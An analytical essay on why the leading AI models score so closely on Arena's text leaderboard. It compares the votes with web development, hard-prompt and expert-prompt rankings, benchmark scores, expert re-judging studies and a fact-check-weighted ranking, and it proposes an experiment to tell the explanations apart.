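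People may value style for its own sake. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate AI answers, 32% of participants praised detail in their written comments and 12% praised brevity. Participants who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, which suggests that some of the preference for length is genuine. The uncorrected ranking is therefore more useful to a company whose staff will read an assistant's answers all day than to a company whose software will only extract a few facts from each answer.

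## Finding out why the top scores are close

The leading models differ in some abilities. Two models with the same score on Arena's text leaderboard in late November 2026 performed very differently as agents, and gaps between models were much wider when voters compared working web pages than when they compared text answers. It is less clear why the text votes don't show these differences. Most text prompts may not need the abilities in which the models differ, or voters may overlook errors or want different things.

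### Four explanations for one small lead

Suppose model A wins 52.8% of its battles with model B, a lead of 19 points. The simplest explanation is that A is slightly better on every kind of prompt.

Another possible reason for the close scores is that most prompts are too easy to separate the top models. If model A wins 64% of battles on the hardest fifth of prompts and half of the rest, it wins 52.8% overall. Voters may also miss differences that a careful judge would notice. If that judge would choose A in 64% of battles, but voters notice the difference in only a fifth of them and guess in the others, A again wins 52.8%.

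The top scores may also be close because voters want different things. If 60% of voters choose model A over model B 64% of the time, and the other 40% choose B 64% of the time, A wins only 52.8% of the votes overall because most of these preferences cancel out.

The score is the same in all four cases, but the explanations predict different leads when someone changes the prompts or the judges.

| Explanation | A's lead on hard prompts only | A's lead with careful experts | A's lead among like-minded voters |
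|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal models | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Easy prompts | 100 | 19 | 19 |
| Missed differences | 19 | 100 | 19 |
| Different preferences | 19 | depends on the experts | 100 or −100 |

Real votes probably reflect a mixture of these. Two models can also be equal on average while differing in quality on almost every prompt, for example if one is better at code and the other at prose.

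### The same models on other tasks

On Arena's web development leaderboard, models write the code for a website and voters compare the results. To do well, a model has to create an appealing application that works as the user intended, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*.

IT之家 reported that the top ten spanned 134 points on web development and 29 on text in mid-November. With those gaps, the leader would beat the tenth model about 68% of the time on web development and 54% on text. By 30 November the spans had narrowed to 77 and 26 points, according to IT之家 (2026).

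New models caused most of the drop in the gap between first and tenth place, from 134 points to 77. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Qwen4 Max and Gemini 4 Neon entered the top ten, which raised the score in tenth place by 41 points. The score of the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, fell by 16 points, which could easily be chance. Claude Fable 5.2 led Claude Opus 5.5 by 23±24 points in mid-November and by 2 points two weeks later, although IT之家 had described the mid-November lead as clear.

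#### How far the scales are comparable

Gaps in points can be compared across Arena's leaderboards because a given gap means the same win chance on each. IT之家 advises against comparing the leaderboards with each other, which is right for the scores themselves. How ties and style are treated also affects the gaps, but leaving out both corrections would probably widen the text gap to only about 50 points, which doesn't explain the whole difference.

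The two top tens also contain different models, often with different reasoning settings. The next table therefore includes only scores for the same model at the same setting on 30 November. The last column is Arena's score for agents, which carry out users' tasks in many steps. It is a percentage called net improvement, so it can't be converted into points.

| Model and setting | Text | Web development | Agent score |
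|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,527±10 | 1,769±15 | 16.1%±0.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,512±8 | 1,765±14 | 18.3%±2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,507±6 | – | 13.9%±1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,502±8 | – | 27.4%±3.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,502±5 | – | 13.2%±2.1 |
| Kimi K3 (Max) | 1,488±4 | 1,658±6 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1,484±4 | 1,671±12 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) | 1,483±8 | 1,683±9 | 3.9%±1.1 |

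The five models with both a text and a web development score span 44 points on text and 111 on web development, so the wider gaps on web development aren't explained by different models being listed. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the older Kimi K3 by 5±9 points on text, a statistical tie, but leads it by 25±11 on web development.

Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 have the same text score, but Fable 5.2's agent score is twice as high. So the two models are not equal in general, though they may be about equal at answering ordinary questions.

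#### Wider gaps but no more clear leads

Web development has wider gaps but far fewer votes. On 30 November, about 22 of the 45 pairs in each top ten differed by more than the margin of error for their difference, without correcting for multiple comparisons. On web development, 16 of those pairs involve Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, which were about 50 points ahead of the other models. The third to tenth models were 28 points apart, about as close as the whole top ten on text.

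The comparison also can't show why voters separate models better on web development. Building a website may be harder than answering a typical text prompt, or a website's faults may be easier to see. For example, a voter is more likely to miss a wrong date in a history answer than a button that does nothing when clicked.

### Hard prompts and expert prompts

If easy prompts hide the differences between models, gaps should widen on hard ones. They did for GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, an early and very unequal pair. In its 2024 paper, LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo judge their answers to 30 prompts on each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, which corresponds to a lead of about 585 points, but only 53.3% on film recommendations, or about 23 points.

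#### Arena's hard prompts

LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) set out seven criteria for a hard prompt: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Meta's Llama 3 70B labelled more than a million prompts by these criteria.

Today's leaders are about as close on hard prompts as on all prompts. On 22 November 2026, the top ten in Arena's hard-prompts category spanned 25 points, from 1,547 to 1,522, compared with 26 on the full text leaderboard. The ten models that led the full leaderboard spanned 31 points on hard prompts, but only 25 without Fable 5.2, which did worse there.

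This is evidence against the easy-prompts explanation, but it isn't very strong. Arena puts almost half of its text votes (4.5 million of 9.2 million) in the hard category. The criteria for that category also describe what a prompt asks for, rather than how often models fail at it. A request for a specific, technically accurate answer to a real problem could meet most of them and still be easy for a 2026 model. Tang and colleagues similarly found that draws were more common only on the very easiest prompts.

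Software questions don't separate the leaders either. On the same date, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's software category by one point, 1,549 to 1,548. At the end of the month, it was fourth on web development, 53±21 points behind Fable 5.2. The Claude model had a different reasoning setting there, and many software questions don't involve building anything. Still, the subject alone doesn't seem to produce the wide gaps on web development.

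Longer conversations may separate models somewhat better. In an Arena table for conversations with more than one turn, the top ten models spanned 59 points. But the leader had only 605 votes and a margin of ±25, and the models ranked second to tenth spanned 40 points.

Narrower categories have fewer votes, so their order is less certain. In Arena's table for hard prompts in English, nine models had rank spreads that started at 1, compared with only three on the full text leaderboard in mid-November.

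#### Arena's expert prompts

In November 2025, Arena launched a more selective category for the hardest prompts from expert users. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares 139 models' scores on these prompts with their general scores, using data from 1 December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed xAI's Grok 4.1 by 5 points on general prompts (1,460 to 1,465) but led it by 105 on expert prompts (1,545 to 1,440), which gives Claude a win chance of about 65% on expert prompts.

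Arena chose this pair as an illustration, and Opus 4.5 gained more on expert prompts than any other model. Most changes were much smaller. The median reasoning model gained 15 points, and the median model without reasoning lost 9. But models varied widely. Opus 4.5, for example, gained 85 points without reasoning and only about 52 with it.

The expert category changes both the prompts and the voters, because the people who write expert prompts usually know the subject. Arena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. The prompts may also have been harder, or the experts may have noticed errors that others would miss or preferred a different kind of answer. The result shows that Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were not equal on expert prompts, but it doesn't show which of these explanations account for the wider gaps.

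### Votes compared with test scores

Votes and tests can differ widely, as they do for Claude Fable 5.2 and Meta's Muse Wonder. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, scored Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026), and Muse Wonder at 44 in a November 2026 report on another Meta model. In the text votes on 30 November, IT之家 listed Muse Wonder at 1,512±6 and Fable 5.2 at 1,502±8. Muse Wonder's lead of 10±10 points is on the edge of a statistical tie, and Fable 5.2's large lead in the tests does not appear in the votes.

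Fable 5.2 used its Max setting in both the Arena and the tests. Both Muse Wonder scores are for the standard model, not the separate Muse Wonder Full, but only the Arena score is certain to be for the Max setting. A lower setting in the tests might explain part of the 21-point gap.

The two measures also capture different things. The Intelligence Index combines difficult tests in areas such as coding, science and agent tasks, mostly with answers that can be marked right or wrong. In text votes, people ask their own questions and pick the answer they prefer. Being better at hard programming tasks doesn't help a model much when someone asks for a polite email.

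People also prefer Fable's work on some tasks. In mid-November, Fable 5.2 (xHigh) led Muse Wonder Full (Max) by 115±25 points on web development. This is a loose comparison because the settings and the Muse model are different. But it suggests that the index and the text votes disagree partly because of the task, not just because votes are a worse measure than tests.

Tests can also show differences between models that everyday prompts rarely reveal. Arena's Peter Gostev built a benchmark of about 155 nonsense questions, which he described in the talk summarised by AI Engineer. One is how much a software team's indentation style affects how often it releases code, compared with the length of its variable names. An AI judge marks whether a model challenges the question or tries to answer it.

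The latest Claude models did best, while the GPT and Gemini models accepted the nonsense about half the time. In March 2026, around the time of these tests, the best text scores of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were only 22 points apart. Few people ask nonsense questions on purpose, so a model's ability to reject them may have little effect on votes. And users whose question contains a mistaken assumption might not notice that the model went along with it.

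Tests don't separate every pair of closely ranked models. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 156.3, each with an uncertainty interval more than 10 points wide. The two models were also only 2 points apart in the late-November text votes. Epoch AI used a higher reasoning setting than Arena, but the models are close on both measures, so they may really be about equal on much of what people ask.

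### How often voters agree with experts

If voters miss important errors, experts who check the answers should agree with each other more often than with the voters. LMSYS tested this in its 2024 paper by having two graduate students re-judge 160 battles. The students spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine. Every battle was between GPT-4 Turbo and a much weaker model.

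Newer studies used outputs that judges can see or run. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), two programmers with more than five years' experience re-judged 470 conversations and ran the code. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), models animated dots to look like a moving body, and two researchers re-judged 150 battles between OpenAI's o3 and weaker models. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers compared AI-written research ideas, with at least two judging each of 3,888 pairs.

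| Study | What people compared | Voters agreed with experts | Experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Answers from GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| LMSYS | Answers from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |
| *BigCodeArena* | Code that judges could run | 80.4% and 86.0% | 83.2% |
| *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* | Animations | 84.3% to 88.7% | 94.9% and 96.2% |
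| *Ideation Arena* | Research ideas | – | 56.8% |

#### Why high agreement can mislead

When one model is much better, two raters can often agree just by chance. In battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama, voters chose GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of the time and one expert chose it 89.4% of the time. Two people who always picked a winner, and chose GPT-4 Turbo at those rates without reading the answers, would agree about 75% of the time. The voters and that expert agreed 72.8% of the time, which is no better than chance.

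Most of the other agreement rates in the LMSYS comparison are above chance, but by less than the raw percentages suggest. For example, voters and the other expert agreed on 77.8% of the Llama battles, but they would have agreed on about 73% by chance.

*BigCodeArena* gives stronger evidence because it corrects for chance with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The experts agreed with the original voters (kappa of 0.61 and 0.72) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.67). Voters who can run the code therefore seem to miss little that an experienced programmer would notice in ten minutes.

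#### How much missed errors narrowed the gap

LMSYS attributed most of the disagreement between experts to questions with no single right answer. It attributed the extra disagreement between voters and experts mainly to voters making mistakes and overlooking factual errors.

To show how much this could have narrowed the gaps, the next table averages the two experts' win rates and converts them into points.

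| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Voters' win rate for GPT-4 Turbo | Experts' win rate | Lead by voters | Lead by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 81.2% | 88.2% | 254 | 349 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 86.0% | 203 | 315 |

The leads were 27% and 36% smaller with voters than with experts. If today's voters narrowed the gaps by the same proportions, the 29-point gap in mid-November would be 40 to 45 points with careful experts, and the top ten would still be close.

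This estimate is rough because the samples were small and today's models may make subtler errors that voters miss more often. None of these studies measured agreement on battles between the current top ten models, which would be much more informative.

Experts can also disagree with each other, especially when there is no right answer. The 56.8% agreement in *Ideation Arena* is well below the other figures. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was about 0.60, which seems high for so little agreement. Both could be right if most disagreements were between a tie and a win rather than between opposite winners.

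### Arena's check of two million claims

On 14 July 2026, Arena (2026) launched an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checks. This is the largest attempt so far to measure errors that voters may have missed. Arena extracted more than 2 million factual claims from the answers in about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. AI agents searched the web and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Arena then calibrated these estimates against a set of verified claims.

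Text answers contained five claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to occur together, but errors are clearly common enough to affect many votes.

#### From fact-checks to a ranking

For each battle, Arena averages the truth probabilities of the claims in each answer, p₁ for model A and p₂ for model B. It then calculates

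A's factuality result = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p₁ − p₂)/T)).

A result above one half favours A. T controls how much a difference in accuracy counts, and Arena sets it so that the factuality results vary as much as the human votes. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful answer and beats a false one.

Arena then looks for the scores that minimise

(1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the factuality results,

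plus a small technical penalty. The weight w is 25% by default. Suppose A wins 55% of the votes against B, but its average factuality result is only 40%. The combined result is 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 40% = 51.25%, so A's lead falls from 35 points to 9.

Arena chose 25% to keep inaccurate models from reaching the top while still respecting people's preferences, according to its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026). On the same page, Arena warns that the checks are "very pedantic" and may not match what people find most useful.

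#### What changed in the ranking

As the factuality weight increased, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily. Arena describes these changes by company but doesn't say how many places each model moved. OpenAI was the only company whose flagship models became steadily more accurate, and Google's Gemini 2.5 models were more accurate than its newer ones.

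Arena also found that most of the models with the highest preference scores fell when ranked by accuracy. This would happen with almost any measure that has little to do with votes, because the models at the top of a ranking by votes are exceptionally good at winning votes and are usually closer to average on other measures. The fall therefore doesn't show that popular models are especially inaccurate, and Arena found a weak positive correlation between preference and accuracy.

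The project shows that models with similar vote scores can differ in accuracy, so votes don't capture everything that matters. But Arena hasn't reported how often voters preferred the less accurate answer, which would be the most direct test of whether they miss errors. Even that figure would need careful interpretation, because a voter may miss an error or may notice a small one and still find the answer more useful.

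More accurate voting also wouldn't necessarily widen the gaps at the top. The Claude and Gemini models lead on votes, and Arena's fact-checks mostly move them down towards the OpenAI models. Errors that voters miss may therefore be making some gaps larger than they should be.

### Whether preferences cancel out

Different preferences among voters are the hardest explanation to test because a leaderboard publishes only the average. The expert prompts show that opposite results can cancel out. Claude Opus 4.5 led Grok 4.1 by 105 points on these prompts, while Grok led by 5 points overall. If expert prompts had made up 5% of the votes in December 2025, those results would have been consistent with an 11-point lead for Grok on the other 95%. But the two groups of voters also asked different questions, so this doesn't show that they would have disagreed about the same answers.

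Scale AI analysed 583,043 prompts from its chat application and reported on its research site, Scale Labs, that people in different professions use AI models differently. This makes it more plausible that they also prefer different answers, but a lawyer and a programmer who ask for different things might still agree on which answer is better.

The *Ideation Arena* results are some evidence, at least for research ideas, against the explanation that top scores are close because large groups of experts have strong and opposite preferences. Individual experts often disagreed, but the ranking stayed stable when the researchers changed the mix of judges and subjects. If large groups had such preferences, changing the mix should have changed the models' positions more. The experts may instead have disagreed mostly about pairs of ideas that were hard to tell apart.

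Arena's voters could be more or less divided than these experts. In 2024, LMSYS expected most of its users to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. If that is still true, other AI users' preferences may be missing from the average.

Repeat votes offer a better test. In the example where 60% of voters favour A and 40% favour B, two votes by the same person would agree 53.9% of the time, and two votes by different people 50.2%. A researcher would need about 1,400 pairs of repeat votes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The log that Chen and colleagues used has a code for each voter, so the test may be possible for older models. But people tend to ask similar questions each time, so the researcher would need voters to judge the same prompts to separate their preferences from their questions.

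### How to tell the explanations apart

The evidence shows that several pairs of models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1, are not equally good at all tasks, though they may still be nearly equal on ordinary text questions. Results in the hard-prompts category count against the simplest version of the idea that scores are close because the prompts are easy, but the expert category shows that a narrower choice of prompts may separate models much better. Voters miss errors, but the 2024 comparison suggests that this narrows the gaps by perhaps a third, which is too little to explain the close scores by itself.

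A new experiment could distinguish between the explanations more directly. Researchers could take a few thousand text battles between the top ten models and show the same answers to ordinary voters and to experts with time to check them. Each person would judge some pairs twice, several weeks apart. The next table shows how often their decisive choices should agree under each explanation.

| What is happening | Two experts | A voter and an expert | The same voter twice |
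|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are equally good | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Voters miss differences | high | about 50% | about 50% |
| People want different things | about 50% | about 50% | high |
| Each model clearly wins on some prompts | high | high | high |

If easy prompts are the cause, agreement should be about 50% on most prompts and high on the few difficult ones. The result in the last row of the table would be the most useful to a buyer, because it would mean the models are equal only on average and the right choice depends on the task.
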